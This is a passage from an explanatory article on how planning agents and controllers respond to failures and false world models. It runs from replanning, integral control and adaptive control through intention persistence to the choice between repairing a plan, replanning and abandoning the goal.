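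Keeping only the most likely outcome fails when no plan can reach the goal through likely outcomes alone. This happened in one travel problem, where that version failed every time and the version that kept all outcomes succeeded every time. The all-outcomes version did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but on the competition's problems it had the highest success rate in five of the nine problem types and the second-highest in the other four.

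### Surprises that nobody can undo

Replanning is useful only if the agent can still reach the goal after the surprise. In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux described problems in which a surprise can make the goal unreachable. In one, you are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. If you call for help, somebody will certainly put it back up. You could also climb down without it, but with a 40 per cent chance of falling to your death.

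Both versions of FF-Replan would climb down. The most-likely-outcome version leaves out the possibility of falling, and the all-outcomes version treats "climb down safely" as an action it can choose. Climbing therefore looks certain to work, and it takes fewer steps than calling for help and using the ladder. If a failed attempt left you on the roof, this would be reasonable, because you would get down after about 1.7 attempts on average (1/0.6). But you only get one attempt, so climbing gives you a 40 per cent chance of dying, which using the ladder would avoid.

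Some competition problems had such dead ends. In 2004, both versions of FF-Replan failed most of their attempts at these, though in one set, where blocks could explode, the other planners never succeeded. In 2006, the all-outcomes version did better on problems with dead ends, partly because many didn't require much care. For example, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in a driving problem with a risk of flat tyres, where Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of route often didn't matter. Its competition record therefore overstates how well it deals with irreversible surprises.

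Yoon and colleagues suggest making FF-Replan more like hindsight optimisation, which simulates many possible futures, makes a plan for each and averages the results. On the roof, climbing would end in a fall in about 40 per cent of the simulated futures, while calling for help would always work, so the planner would call for help. It would still plan as if outcomes were certain within each future, but it could no longer choose which outcomes occur.

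After a surprise, FF-Replan keeps its goal, its simplified model, and a table of the actions it has planned for particular situations. It makes a new plan only when it reaches a situation that isn't in the table. The model stays the same however often an action fails, so repeated failures don't change how FF-Replan plans.

### Replanning before the failure

A robot can foresee some irreversible failures. For example, it can check whether the pan is dirty before it fries an egg. *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this kind of check before each step of a household task.

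The system builds a scene graph from a colour and depth image. The graph lists the relevant objects, their states (such as "open" or "empty") and how they are arranged. The system then compares this graph with graphs from earlier, successful attempts at similar steps. The score for each comparison is the average of three similarity measures: how well the objects match, how many of their relations match, and whether each object has a similar number of relations. If no earlier scene scores at least 0.9, a language model explains what might go wrong and then revises the plan.

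Suppose the robot is about to put a plate in a microwave. The graph from a successful attempt has three objects and two relations between them. The current scene differs only by a bowl inside the microwave, which adds one object and one relation. The objects score 3/4 and the relations 2/3, so even if the third measure were a perfect 1, the average would be about 0.81. The robot stops and takes the bowl out first.

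With nineteen matching objects and nineteen matching relations, the same bowl would lower the first two measures only to 0.95. The average would stay above 0.9, so the robot would go ahead. Limiting the graph to relevant objects, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but the system then has to work out which objects are relevant.

The team tested the system in a simulated home, on tasks they had set up so that some failures would be irreversible:

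| When the robot replans | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Before a predicted failure | 70% | 109 seconds |
| After each detected failure | 30% | 134 seconds |
| After the whole task | 20% | 151 seconds |
| Never | 0% | 85 seconds |

These results show how much an early check can help when failures are hard to undo, but the tasks were designed to favour early checks. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, the system detected about 94 per cent of the failures. Every scenario contained a failure, so a robot that always stopped to replan would have scored 100 per cent, and so the test didn't measure how often the system would interrupt a plan that was going to work.

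Waiting for an action to fail before replanning can be good enough when the robot can try again. In *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025), a model that interprets images revised the plan after another program reported that an action had failed. On a real robot arm that moved objects from a table into a container, it replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials. Many of the errors in these trials came from an inaccurate grip.

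The robot in Yu and colleagues' system keeps its goal, the remaining steps of its plan and a library of scenes in which similar steps succeeded. Before each step, it builds a new scene graph and compares it with the library, so the check doesn't depend on an old model of the room. But the comparison tests only whether the scene suits the next step, while PLANEX's kernels also include facts that later steps rely on. If the robot saw at the start of a recipe that the only pan was broken, a kernel would already be false, but the comparison might not reveal the problem until it was time to fry the egg.

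## What can an agent do when its world model is wrong?

If a planner finds out that a pan is broken, it can correct that one fact and plan again. Being wrong about what its own actions do is a harder problem, because every new plan is then based on the same mistake. Control engineers dealt with this problem decades before robots could plan, and they found that replanning from a false model often works.

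Suppose a small boat has to reach a mooring 16 metres further along a canal and stay there. Once a second, its controller measures the remaining distance and sets the thrust. The controller's model is a single number, b̂, the estimated distance in metres that one unit of thrust moves the boat in a second. The true value is *b*.

If the controller plans the whole trip in advance and never measures again, it uses 16/b̂ units of thrust in total. The boat then travels 16*b*/b̂ metres and misses the mooring by 16(1 − *b*/b̂) metres.

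If the controller replans every second, it tries each time to cover the whole remaining distance *e*, so it sets a thrust of *e*/b̂. The boat moves *eb*/b̂ metres, which leaves

new *e* = (1 − *b*/b̂) × *e*.

Each replan multiplies the error by the same factor. The error dies away if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so replanning succeeds if *b*/b̂ is between 0 and 2. Some results with b̂ = 1 are below, where a minus sign means that the boat has gone past the mooring:

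| True effect *b* | Factor | Miss without replanning | Distance left after 1, 2 and 3 seconds of replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8, 4, 2 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −24 | −24, 36, −54 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 24, 36, 54 |

In the first row, the model is wrong by a factor of two and stays wrong, but the boat still gets very close to the mooring. In the other two rows, replanning does worse than a blind plan. The boat with the strong motor overcorrects. In the last row, every new plan drives the boat the wrong way, as it did for the agent with crossed wires in the grid.

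### A push that never stops

Suppose the motor works as the model predicts (*b* = b̂ = 1), but a current that the model omits pushes the boat back 2 metres every second. The controller sets a thrust of 16, and the boat covers 14 metres. The controller then sets a thrust of 2, which the current exactly cancels. The boat stays permanently 2 metres short, although it measures its position correctly and replans every second. With a half-strength motor, it would stay 4 metres short.

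Responding more strongly helps only a little. If the controller sets the thrust to *k* times the remaining distance, the boat stops 2/*k* metres short. But *k* has to be less than 2, or the boat overshoots by more each time. The boat therefore always ends up more than a metre away.

The controller can solve the problem by remembering one number, the error in its prediction. After the first second, the boat has moved 14 metres instead of the predicted 16, so the controller stores an error of −2 and assumes that the next move will also fall 2 metres short. It sets a thrust of 4, which covers the last 2 metres and makes up for the current. After that, it sets a thrust of 2 every second and the boat stays at the mooring.

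This also works if the motor has only half its supposed strength. The remaining distance goes from 16 to 10, 2, −3, −4, −2.5 and −0.5, then settles at zero. The stored error settles at −4, which is the combined effect of the current and the weak motor at the thrust that holds the boat still, and the model remains wrong about both.

With the stored error, the distances follow a new rule:

new *e* = (1 − *b*/b̂) × (2 × present *e* − previous *e*).

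The current doesn't appear in this rule, so it works for any constant current. However, the error now goes to zero only if *b*/b̂ is between 0 and 4/3, so the memory makes the boat less tolerant of a motor that is stronger than expected. Adding only half of each new prediction error to the stored number raises the upper limit to 1.6. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026) use an adjustable fraction like this in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, where it can also smooth out noisy measurements.

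The stored error is also a running total of the remaining distances, with the sign reversed. The controller always plans to be at the mooring one second later, so any remaining distance is the error in its latest corrected prediction. In the last example, the first three remaining distances add up to 10 + 2 − 3 = 9, and the stored error is then −9. Engineers call responding to accumulated error "integral control".

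### The internal model principle

When the boat is at the mooring, its error is zero, but the controller still has to supply a thrust of 2. A stimulus-response rule could assign a thrust of 2 to an error of zero, but that would work for only one current. To hold the boat against any constant current, the controller needs an inner state that can change while the measured error stays the same.

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham turned this idea into a theorem, the internal model principle, in 1976. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reviews what followed from it. The theorem applies to controllers that remove the error completely, even when the properties of the controlled system vary. Such a controller must use feedback of the error and must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the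 exogenous signals". The exogenous signals are the outside influences the controller has to cope with, such as the current.

This kind of model contains much less information than a map. It describes how the disturbance changes over time, but not how large it is. For a constant current, the controller needs only one stored number that keeps its value while the error is zero. For a tidal current that rises and falls with a known period, it needs two stored numbers and a rule that makes them oscillate with that period. If the current instead grew by 0.1 metres per second every second, a boat with one stored number would always be correcting for the previous second's current, and would stay 0.1 metres short.

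So three things must persist while the boat holds its place: the target, the rule for how the disturbance changes, and the stored value that the rule updates. The designer can build in the first two, but the boat has to find the third itself. A sensor that measured the current could replace the stored value only if b̂ were exactly right. With a half-strength motor, a boat that added a thrust of 2 to counter the measured current would still stop 2 metres short.

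Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version of the principle that isn't restricted to linear systems. He assumes that nothing from outside affects the controller while the error is zero, so the controller must then produce the right commands on its own. If the outside world also affects the controller in a way that reveals the world's state, the controller's states must change in step with the world's, and no two states of the world can share a controller state. Wonham adds that the principle covers only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves open the question of learning.

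Bacteria seem to use integral control too. *Escherichia coli* swims towards food by responding to changes in concentration. When the concentration is constant, at any level, the bacterium's internal signal returns to its baseline. Bin and colleagues explain that chemical marks on its receptors (methylation) serve as the memory by accumulating the difference between the signal and its baseline. After a sudden change in concentration, the marks are out of date until they adjust to the new level.

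The theorem needs a condition such as robustness to changes in the system. Otherwise, a device whose output never changed would count as perfectly adapted without containing a model of anything, like the darkroom regulator in the good regulator theorem. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, replaces robustness with a condition better suited to biology. It requires the output to react to sudden changes in the input, as the bacterium's signal does.

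### Keeping the model or revising it

Model predictive control works like the boat but looks further ahead. It replans at every step but doesn't revise its model of what actions do. According to *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020), the most standard way to compensate for a mismatch between model and reality is to add a constant disturbance to the model and keep re-estimating it. Heinze Faro and colleagues explain that the controller needs to store one disturbance for each quantity it measures. It can't guarantee that every error will disappear if it stores fewer, and an ordinary estimator can't tell the disturbances apart if it stores more. A boat that measured its position both along and across the canal would store two.

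It also matters what the controller attributes its error to. Suppose the boat's controller attributed the error to a position sensor that read 2 metres too low. It would shift its estimates of the boat's position and the mooring's position by the same amount, so the estimated distance between them, and therefore the thrust, would stay the same. A second later it would estimate that the sensor was off by 4 metres.

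Heinze Faro and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated chemical reactor. When they increased the inflow by 10 per cent, a controller that attributed its errors to constant offsets in its measurements never got back to its targets. One quantity in its model, like the boat's position, accumulated whatever was added to it, so the controller couldn't distinguish such an offset from the reactor's own behaviour. When the researchers changed the model so that this quantity kept only 90 per cent of its value at each step, the controller reached its targets in the same reactor. A different design, which did not rely on measurement offsets, succeeded with both models.

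Adaptive control revises the model itself. A thrust of 16 moves the boat with *b* = 2.5 forwards 40 metres, which is 24 metres past the mooring. An adaptive controller then changes b̂ to 40/16 = 2.5 and sets a thrust of −9.6, which brings the boat back to the mooring. With *b* = −0.5, the first thrust moves the boat 8 metres backwards. The controller changes b̂ to −0.5 and sets a thrust of −48, which moves the boat 24 metres forwards to the mooring. Replanning alone would never have got either boat there, but with adaptive control both arrive in two seconds.

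If both the motor's strength and the current are unknown, one observation isn't enough to determine them. Suppose a thrust of 16 moves the boat 6 metres. The motor could have half its supposed strength against a current of 2, or full strength against a current of 10. If a thrust of 20 then moves the boat 8 metres, the four extra units of thrust added 2 metres, so the motor's strength *b* is 0.5 and the current is 2.

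A boat that has reached its mooring no longer gets this kind of information, because it repeats the same thrust and observes the same result. An agent that has reached its goal may therefore keep a false model. When Heinze Faro and colleagues build a controller from recorded data, they require the recorded commands to be "persistently exciting", which means varied enough to reveal how the system responds. To get that variety, an agent may have to act in ways that don't directly serve its goal.

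### Reusing the last error in a learned model

Many robots now use predictors learned from images, which nobody can correct by changing a single number. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reuses the last error, without retraining the predictor, to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same hidden disturbance. This helps to determine whether the agent missed its goal because of a bad decision or bad luck.

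The paper proves that a predictor can't learn the answer from ordinary records alone, however many there are. No record contains the results of two different actions under the same disturbance, and two worlds can have identical records while disagreeing about what the other action would have done. The proposed estimate is:

outcome of the other action = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken.

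With the full-strength motor and the current of 2, a thrust of 16 moved the boat 14 metres. The estimate for a thrust of 18 is 14 + 18 − 16 = 16 metres, which is correct. With the half-strength motor, a thrust of 16 moved the boat only 6 metres, so the rule gives a thrust of 26 to cover 16 metres. That thrust would move the boat only 11 metres. The rule works for the current because the current changes the distance by the same amount at any thrust, but it fails for the weak motor because the distance lost grows with the thrust.

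In four simulated environments, including a robot hand and a liquid-carrying task, the uncorrected predictor explained 38–46 per cent of the variation in what the other actions would have done. The correction raised this share to 86–96 per cent. Even a predictor with a perfect simulator explained only about half of the variation, because it didn't use the observed outcome.

The stored error helps with later steps mainly when the disturbance lasts. In tests of three consecutive steps, the correction raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent when a single fault persisted throughout. When each step had a new disturbance, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4–15 percentage points.

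The correction also fails when objects collide, which limits its use with obstacles. In one environment, the disturbance could determine whether a pusher touched a block. Even with perfect average predictions, estimates of the block's motion explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation with the correction, compared with 20–39 per cent without it.

The boat's stored error has a similar weakness. Suppose a closed lock gate stops the boat 5 metres from the mooring. The controller responds to the gate as it would to a current, adding 5 units of thrust every second because the boat stays 5 metres away. Engineers call this windup. The stored error can compensate for a steady push, but the boat needs a model that includes closed gates to get past this one.

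### Adding a wall to the map

In *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, Danieli and Lepperød (2026) built a simulated agent that adds new walls to its model. The agent can't see, but it tracks its own movements. As it explores, it creates simulated place cells that become the points of a map. When it bumps into something, a collision signal tags the cells active there. Rewards tag cells in a similar way. To reach a reward, the agent searches the network of cells for a path, and it is less likely to choose one that passes through tagged boundaries.

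After 5,000 time steps, the researchers inserted a wall between the agent's starting position and the goal. At first the agent kept planning from its old map, so it collided much more often and collected far fewer rewards. The collisions tagged new cells along the wall, which updated the map. When the updated map still didn't produce a working route, the agent explored to find one. It reached the reward in 55 of 64 trials, and the researchers attribute the nine failures to the randomness of its exploration.

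D* Lite removes a blocked move from consideration, whereas these tags only discourage the agent from going near a wall. The learning rule can also weaken a tag when the agent passes the tagged place without colliding. But the planner steers the agent away from tagged places, so the agent could take a long time to discover that a wall is gone.

A moved reward causes less trouble because the agent's plan takes it to the old location. When it finds nothing there, the failed prediction weakens the old tag, and the agent starts exploring again.

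### Writing the missing physics

The navigator can learn where walls are, but its designers had to build the concept of a wall into its model. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that can add new kinds of cause to its model. The system starts with a physics simulator that covers motion and contact but omits causes such as glue, wind and heating. A language model then writes code to add whatever is missing.

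The system works roughly as follows, though it can vary the order:

1. It estimates the unknown quantities, such as how long glue takes to set, and keeps a range of plausible values instead of one best guess.
2. It simulates possible plans with many values drawn from that range and picks the plan that succeeds most often.
3. It lists the expected result of each step, such as "these two blocks are attached", and checks it after the step. If the result is more likely false than true, the robot stops.
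4. It then changes the plan, runs an experiment, re-estimates the quantities or rewrites the code.

The system rewrites the code when no values of the existing quantities can explain what happened. Suppose two glued blocks come apart in one lift and hold together in another, although they looked the same both times. The current scene can't explain the difference, so the system may add a hidden quantity for how long the blocks have been touching, and a rule that they bond once that time passes a threshold.

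The system can choose an experiment by calculating how much information each candidate should provide. Suppose that if the robot lifts the blocks now, they will hold under half of the plausible setting times and separate under the other half. With a reliable sensor, lifting them provides one bit of information, because the result rules out half of the setting times. The lift provides no information if the result would be the same under every setting time. It also provides none if the blocks have a 50 per cent chance of holding under every setting time, even though the result is as hard to predict as in the first case.

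Liang and colleagues tested the system on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. A run counted as a success only if the robot solved every training and test problem.

| System | Successful runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| EMPIRIC given the correct physics from the start | 25 |
| No simulator supplied | 16 |
| Physics simulator and scene supplied, but not the system's learning method | 14 |
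| Writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| EMPIRIC without built-in estimation of unknown quantities | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |

The last two versions did worst at releasing balloons so that a box would settle at a certain height. They failed in five of their ten runs, each time because a balloon burst on the ceiling. The robot couldn't undo a release, so a slightly wrong estimate could end the run. Both versions succeeded every time on tasks where they could correct mistakes, such as filling and heating jugs. This fits the boat case, where replanning made up for a false model as long as a mistake could be undone.

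A learned model could also be useful while partly wrong. When the robot was building a bridge, its simulator mispredicted the position of the lifted beam. The robot used the simulator to check individual placements but measured the beam's actual tilt before deciding when to let go.

The system also ran on a real robot with a fan and two dominoes. After two gusts, it estimated the strength of the wind and the weights of the dominoes. It predicted that the fan couldn't move the heavier domino far enough, so it stood the lighter one upwind to knock the heavier one along. The heavier domino slid 9.9 centimetres, compared with a prediction of 10.1 ± 2.3. This was a single recorded run, and the robot already had the shapes of the objects. In the simulated tasks, the system took a median of 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the system with no simulator.

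### Bad luck, a misread state or a false model

All of these methods rely on an assumption about what caused a surprise. The boat's controller attributes it to a steady push, and the navigator attributes a collision to a wall. But a surprise usually has several possible causes that require different responses.

Suppose a robot pushes a door and it doesn't open. If the door has stuck, as it does on one push in ten, the robot should try again. If the robot is facing a wall panel instead, it should work out where it is. If somebody has locked the door for good, the robot should change its model and take another route. Say that before the push, the robot had a 5 per cent chance of being in the wrong place and the door had a 1 per cent chance of being locked.

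The robot can update these chances with the same calculation as the grid agent whose wheels might have slipped. After one failure, the products are 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.094 for bad luck, 0.05 for the wrong place and 0.01 for a locked door. The robot then pushes twice more without success, looks for the door frame and detects it. Its camera detects a frame 95 per cent of the time when one is there and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't one.

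| Explanation | Before the push | After one failed push | After three failed pushes | After seeing the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, unlocked door (bad luck) | 94% | 61% | 2% | 7% |
| Wrong place (misread state) | 5% | 32% | 82% | 19% |
| Locked door (false model) | 1% | 6% | 16% | 74% |

After one failure, bad luck is still the best explanation, so the robot would usually be wrong to revise its model straight away. More failed pushes make bad luck unlikely, but the robot can't use them to tell a locked door from a wall panel, because neither will open. It is still five times as likely to be in the wrong place as at a locked door. To find out which, it has to do something other than push, such as look around.

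The robot also has to remember its earlier failures. If it treated every push as the first, it would attribute each failure to chance and keep pushing, as FF-Replan would. The calculation assumes that an unlocked door sticks independently on each push. If damp weather makes the door stick all day, three failures are much weaker evidence against the door being unlocked.

EMPIRIC deals with part of this problem by estimating where objects are from its observations alone, without using the physics it has learned. A mistake about wind or glue therefore can't distort these estimates. The disadvantage is that EMPIRIC can't use correct physics to improve them, even when the camera's view is poor.

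As with the courier's landslide, the true explanation may be missing from the robot's list. If someone is leaning against the other side of the door, the robot will probably conclude that the door is locked and may keep avoiding it long after the person has left.

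## When should an agent keep, repair or replace its plan, or give up the goal?

An agent that has worked out why an action failed still has to decide how much to change. If a delivery robot finds a door locked, it can come back later, change the part of its plan that used the door, plan the whole delivery again, or give up and take the parcel home. The robot delivers nothing while it chooses between these options.

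In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed an account of intention centered on the time and effort that deliberation takes. People can't weigh all their options at every moment, so they settle some questions in advance. An intention, on his account, is a commitment that limits later deliberation. Suppose you intend to fly to Boston on Saturday. You no longer consider options that you believe conflict with the flight, such as having lunch at home that day. You also need to work out how to get to the airport, but you can leave that until later in the week.

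Intentions are only useful in this way if people don't keep reconsidering them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, says Bratman thought that intentions should be appropriately resistant to change. Makowski adds another norm, plasticity, mainly for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. An example might be a driver who finds a street closed and turns into the next one without asking whether the trip is still a good idea.

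### A goal that persists

In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed part of Bratman's account in logic. In their definition, an agent has a persistent goal *p* if:

1. it wants *p* to be true at some later time;
2. it believes that *p* is false now;
3. it will go on wanting *p* at least until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

This lets the agent change its plan as often as it likes. A robot with the persistent goal of delivering a parcel could try ten routes in turn. The third condition depends on what the agent believes, so a mistaken belief can make it stop too early or too late. A robot that gave up because one door was locked might have overlooked another way in. Bug1 gives up only after a test proves that the target is unreachable.

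Cohen and Levesque recognised that such commitment is fanatical, because the agent must keep the goal even if it becomes absurdly expensive. They therefore defined a second version, in which the agent wants *p* for a reason and may also drop *p* if it stops believing that reason. The robot could then turn back if it learned that the customer had cancelled the order. But if the customer still wants the parcel and the only remaining route costs more than the parcel is worth, the robot has to continue unless its designer included the cost in the reason.

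### Bold and cautious agents

An agent also has to decide how often to check whether its goal and plan still make sense. Ideally it would check only when doing so would change its mind, but it usually can't know that in advance.

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world. Experimenters could adjust both the robot and the world to test the hypothesis that the best way to deliberate depends on the surroundings. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a series of experiments in a simplified Tileworld. Holes appeared on a grid, and an agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. A bold agent finished its current plan before it reconsidered, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

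The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time on deliberation that rarely changed anything. The cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly, because it noticed when the hole it was heading for had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose every hole is ten minutes away and the cautious agent's checks add one minute to each trip. If a hole has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing each minute, the bold agent succeeds on 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of its trips. It makes six trips an hour, so it reaches about 5.4 holes. The cautious agent succeeds slightly less often because its trips are longer, but it abandons a trip as soon as the hole vanishes. The table also includes an agent that receives a free signal when its hole vanishes:

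| Holes reached per hour | 1% chance of vanishing per minute | 10% chance per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Cautious agent | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Agent with a free signal | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The last agent does best in both worlds because it doesn't spend time on checks that find nothing. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered after particular events, such as the loss of the target, and these did better than simply bold agents. Shakey's kernels similarly listed the facts whose loss should interrupt the plan. But an agent that reconsiders only when something goes wrong will miss some opportunities. For example, if a new hole opens two minutes away, the agent in the last row walks past it.

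### Is it easier to repair a plan than to make a new one?

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proved that changing part of a plan is no easier, in the worst case, than starting again. The paper studied plans made of actions with preconditions and effects, like Shakey's. Deciding whether such a plan exists and adapting an old plan to a new problem are both PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method for either takes impractically long on some large problems.

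Adapting a plan can be hard even when the old and new problems are almost identical. Suppose there were a quick way to adapt any plan when its goal gained a single fact. You could start with an empty plan for an empty goal, add the facts of a difficult goal one by one, and adapt the plan each time. That would solve the difficult problem quickly, so at least one of the adaptations must be hard.

Nebel and Koehler also found that keeping as much as possible of the old plan can be harder than planning from scratch. For some restricted types of problem, a planner can quickly find out whether a plan exists. But finding out whether there is a plan that keeps at least *k* of the old actions is NP-complete, so almost all experts believe that no method can do it quickly in every case. This holds even if the starting situation is unchanged and the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

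Keeping as much of an old plan as possible is difficult because the planner has to find out which of the old actions can still belong together in a working plan. For a plan of 20 actions, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of actions to keep. A planner that starts afresh doesn't have to make this choice, because it can accept any plan that works.

These results concern the worst case, and reuse often saves time in practice, as it did when D* Lite reused its previous search. But they do show that speed alone is a poor reason to insist on changing the plan as little as possible. Nebel and Koehler concluded that making minimal changes only makes sense if dropping actions already in the plan carries a large penalty.

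### Plan stability

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that keeping a new plan similar to the old one is valuable. People who watch or work with an agent rely on knowing what it will do next. We can measure the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Suppose you have planned a train journey, a hotel, a museum visit and dinner with a friend, and the hotel closes. Booking another hotel removes one action and adds one, so the distance is 2. A new plan with a flight, another hotel and a concert removes all four actions, including the dinner your friend was expecting, and adds three, so the distance is 7.

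Fox and colleagues built a repair method on LPG, a planner that improves a draft plan through local changes. In their experiments, it kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could find the new plan faster. Tewari (2026) cites some of their figures in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. In one set of transport problems, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. Replanning sometimes kept only 15–20 per cent of the original plan. Repair had a bigger advantage on larger problems.

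This doesn't contradict Nebel and Koehler. LPG's local changes tend to stay close to the old plan, but LPG doesn't have to prove that no other plan would keep more of it, so it avoids the extra work that makes strict preservation hard.

### Three ways to revise a trip

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on travel plans that a traveller had already accepted. The disruptions made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 375 had a valid new itinerary. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that the request was impossible. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them had a solution.

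The methods differ in how they use the old itinerary:

- **Full replanning** ignores it. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver then looks for an itinerary that meets them.
- **Hierarchical repair** treats the trip as a task made of smaller tasks. It finds the action that no longer works and replans the small task containing it, then moves up to a larger task if that fails. The program, IPyHOPPER, is one of the repair algorithms that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) evaluates.
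- **Local editing** has a language model add, replace or delete individual items.

These are the results when the two methods that need a language model used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures for changes and for what survived include only successful revisions:

| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
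| Success with several | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Average changes, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average changes, several | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Old itinerary kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Old itinerary kept, several | 57% | 87% | 86% |

With one disruption, replanning succeeded in just one more case than hierarchical repair but made over six times as many changes. With several disruptions, it succeeded in eight more cases out of 200. But with either of two other language models, replanning succeeded in only about 85 per cent of these cases, fewer than hierarchical repair.

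Finding small changes sometimes took a lot of computation. For a single disruption, local editing used about seventeen times as much text from its language model as replanning did. Hierarchical repair used no language model and usually took about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit without an answer in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

The 125 impossible requests tested whether a method would give up when no valid itinerary existed. Replanning with Gemini and hierarchical repair recognised all of them. With other models, replanning recognised as few as 85 and local editing as few as 60. Yuan and colleagues counted a timeout as a failure rather than a correct refusal, since failing to find an itinerary doesn't show that none exists. All 125 cases involved the same kind of conflict, though, so a high score doesn't show that a method can detect impossible goals in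 general.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repairing a plan instead of replanning, because the methods also differed in the options they could consider, the feedback they received and their computing limits. The disruptions were artificial and arrived all at once, before the trip began, so the comparison didn't test changing a plan mid-trip.

### A threshold for repair

Tewari's paper, from November 2026, uses a mathematical model to derive a rule for choosing between repair, replanning and giving up, based on the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to check again. The rule depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet tested it on working agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses a possible financial interest in the subject.

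The model compares three values:

- repair = *V* − quality lost − cost of the repair − σ × actions changed
- replan = *V* − cost of planning − σ × actions changed
- give up = *W*

Here *V* is the value of following the best available plan, and *W* is the value of doing something else, such as handing the problem to a person. The stability penalty σ is the burden that each changed action places on people or other agents who relied on the old plan.

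Deeper damage makes a plan harder to repair, lowers the quality of the repaired plan and means the repair must change more actions. The value of repair therefore falls as the damage gets deeper. The value of replanning stays the same, because a new plan takes the same effort to make however little of the old one still works. Once repair becomes worse than the alternatives, it stays worse. The agent should repair the plan up to that point. Beyond it, the agent should replan if a new plan is worth more than *W*, and otherwise give up.

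Tewari illustrates this with a plan of 30 remaining actions, where *V* is 40, *W* is 30 and a new plan costs 3 to compute and changes 24 actions. With Tewari's formulas for the cost and quality of repairs, the values are:

| Stability price σ | Repair, 20% damage | Repair, 50% damage | Repair, 80% damage | Replan | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 29.7 | 37 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 38.0 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 31 | 30 |
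| 0.5 | 37.7 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 25 | 30 |

If changing the plan carries no penalty, the agent should repair it at 20 per cent damage and replan at 50 or 80 per cent. With a penalty of 0.25, it should also repair at 50 per cent, even though a new plan would be better than the repaired one. With a penalty of 0.5, replanning is worth less than giving up, so the agent should repair at 20 and 50 per cent and give up at 80 per cent.

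### How damage spreads through a plan

How many steps an agent must recheck when one breaks depends on how the steps rely on one another. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each relies on the one before. If the first step breaks, the agent has to recheck all ten, but if the last breaks, it has to recheck only that one. If every step is equally likely to break, the agent rechecks an average of (10 + 9 + … + 1)/10 = 5.5 steps. If the same ten steps form two independent chains of five, a break affects only its own chain, and the average falls to (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/5 = 3.

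Tewari's general formula for one broken step is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step relies on the other, directly or indirectly. The single chain has 45 such pairs, which gives 1 + 45/10 = 5.5. The two chains have 10 pairs each, which gives 1 + 20/10 = 3. Planners could therefore make a plan easier to repair by avoiding unnecessary dependencies.

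These averages are upper limits on the real damage. If a traveller replaces a closed hotel with one across the street, everything planned for the next day still works, but the formula counts as damage each later step that relied on having a hotel.

### Checking the damage first

An agent often doesn't know how deep the damage is until it investigates. In the example with a stability price of 0.25, suppose 20 and 80 per cent damage are equally likely. Repairing without checking is worth (38.0 + 28.2)/2 = 33.1 on average, more than the 31 from replanning. An agent that checks first can repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, for an average of (38.0 + 31)/2 = 34.5. Checking is therefore better than repairing straight away if it reduces the value by less than 1.4, the difference between the two averages. If the damage could only be 20 or 50 per cent, checking would be worthless, because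 repair is the best choice in both cases.

Tewari also considers a series of disruptions. If every revision carries a fixed penalty, an agent should tolerate small problems and keep following a plan it would no longer choose. Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to work with later. If this burden grows large enough, the agent should replace a much-repaired plan, even if the latest damage is shallow. A repair that tidied up the plan would break this assumption.

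### If planning cost nothing

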